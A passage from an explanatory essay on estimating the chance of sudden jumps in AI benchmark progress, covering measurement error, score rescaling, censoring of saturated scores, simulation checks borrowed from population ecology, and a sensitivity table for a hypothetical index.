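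Farmer and Lafond also had short series, often with only 15 or 20 points. They assumed that every technology follows the same kind of random process, with its own trend and volatility, and pooled the forecast errors from all 53 technologies. This let them estimate, for example, a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

If some benchmarks have much noisier scores than others, pooling their increments produces a heavy tail, just as mixing 1-point and 4-point errors does. Forecasters therefore have to remove the error before rescaling each benchmark's increments. Many benchmarks also test the same models, so one strong release can produce twenty record improvements that are not independent.

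Some jumps are so large that the fitted spread hardly affects their estimated chance. *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, a forum post written when the best time horizon was about 2 hours, considers the chance of reaching 2,000 hours within six months. That would take ten doublings, or about five years of progress at the pace the post assumes. If the estimate of the current time horizon were off by a factor of two, the jump would still take nine or eleven doublings. A normal distribution fitted to past increments would give a chance of practically zero with or without the error.

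The post instead uses two earlier breakthroughs. It estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth 9 to 15 months of progress, and that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was worth at least five years in its narrow field. From these it puts the probability at less than 2%, which the author raises to about 3% to allow for unknown factors. METR has since measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, which leaves about seven doublings. The 3% is a judgment about the tail, and two examples are too few to test it.

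### A defensible procedure

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the risk that an animal population will collapse, because their series of counts are short and contain both real fluctuations and counting errors. In *Combined Influences of Model Choice, Data Quality, and Data Quantity*, Rueda-Cediel, Anderson and colleagues (2015) tested how well different models predict a decline over ten years. They note that the fluctuations and the errors both affect the estimated risk, as do the length of the series and the choice of model. Forecasters of AI progress can borrow ecologists' way of checking these estimates.

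The forecaster should choose a scale on which the typical size of past increments stayed steady, record the reason, and use the same scale for the newest releases. If guessing earns credit or some items are impossible, the scores need correcting before the scale is chosen, for example by rescaling them as Epoch AI did for WeirdML. With a guessing score of 25% and a best achievable score of 90%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(90 − 25), or 54%.

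Repeated runs measure the random part of the error, and testing the same models with the old and new harness measures the offset between them. The error then has to be on the same scale as the scores. On a test with a rerun error of 1.5 points at a score of 50%, the error in logits is about 0.06. At 95%, the error falls to roughly 0.65 points but rises to 0.14 logits, so each score needs its own error in the fit.

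Published error bars may not be the right measure of the error to subtract from observed volatility. The bars in Ho and colleagues' chart of estimated capabilities show how far a model's capability can move before the fit becomes 5% worse, which isn't a standard error. Other intervals include errors that neighbouring models share. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, but none of the 13 records in its trend fit is more than 2.2 points from the line. If every record had an independent error of that size, we would expect at least one to be about 4 points away. Most of the uncertainty must therefore be shared, and subtracting all of it would remove real volatility too.

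If two tests of the same models have independent errors, the covariance between their measured gains estimates the variance of the real gains, because the errors don't affect the covariance. METR's old and new task suites have three steps in common, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The measured gains vary by 0.2 to 0.3 doublings on each suite, but the covariance between the suites is slightly negative. These steps therefore give no sign that some real gains were larger than others, although three steps are far too few to rule it out.

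The forecaster can then estimate progress volatility and measurement error together, for example with a state-space model, using every tested model and not just the record holders. The result will be uncertain, as a simpler calculation with a known error shows. With 12 quarterly increments on the hypothetical index, the estimated variance of the increments would be about 6.75, give or take 3. After subtracting 4.5 for measurement error, the real quarterly variance could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to a little over 5, so the annual volatility could be anywhere from 0 to about 4.6 points.

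This uncertainty about volatility makes jumps more likely than the best single estimate suggests. Suppose annual volatilities of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 points are equally likely. The chances of a year at least 9 points above the trend are practically zero, 0.13% and 2.3% respectively, which average 0.8%. Using only the middle volatility gives 0.13%, about a sixth of that average.

Saturated scores should stay in the data as lower limits. If a model goes from 90% to 100% on a test with 100 items, the logit of its new score is infinite. Replacing 100% with 99.5% gives a gain of 3.1 logits, but that replacement value is arbitrary. With 100 correct answers out of 100, the true pass rate is at least 97% with 95% confidence, so the model gained at least 1.3 logits. The fit then uses the probability of a gain at least that large. Statisticians call this censoring, and the trimmed Hill estimator treats a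 suspicious outlier in much the same way.

A step to borrow from ecology is testing the whole procedure on simulated data. In *Improving risk assessments in conservation ecology*, Ono, Langangen and Stenseth (2019) fitted a state-space model to 627 population series and found that the risk estimates could be badly biased. They then simulated data from the fitted models and estimated the risk again from the simulated series, which let them recover the correct values. Large biases were more likely in short series and in highly variable populations.

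For a benchmark series, the simulation should copy the real release dates, measurement errors, ceiling and rule for keeping records. The forecaster knows the true chance of a jump in the simulated data, so any systematic gap between the estimate and the true chance shows how much to correct the original result. On the hypothetical index, for example, the test would show that scaling up raw quarterly increments gives an estimate of 4.2% when the true chance is 0.13%.

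Finally, the forecaster should repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices and report all the results. For the hypothetical index, the chance of a year at least 9 points above the trend would be:

| Analysis | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Raw quarterly increments, scaled up | 4.2% |
| Error removed, volatility known to be 3 points | 0.13% |
| Same, with heavy-tailed quarterly changes (t with five degrees of freedom) | 0.36% |
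| Same, with a normal distribution and a trend estimated from three years of scores | 0.5% |
| Same, with a known trend and a volatility of 1.5, 3 or 4.5 points | 0.8% |

The last three rows change one assumption at a time, so making all three changes together would probably give a chance above 0.8%. With a real series, the forecaster should also run the analysis on at least one other scale, such as logits instead of index points, and define the jump in a way that applies on every scale, such as two years of ordinary progress within one year. If the estimates differ by a factor of ten between scales, the forecaster should report that range instead of the average.
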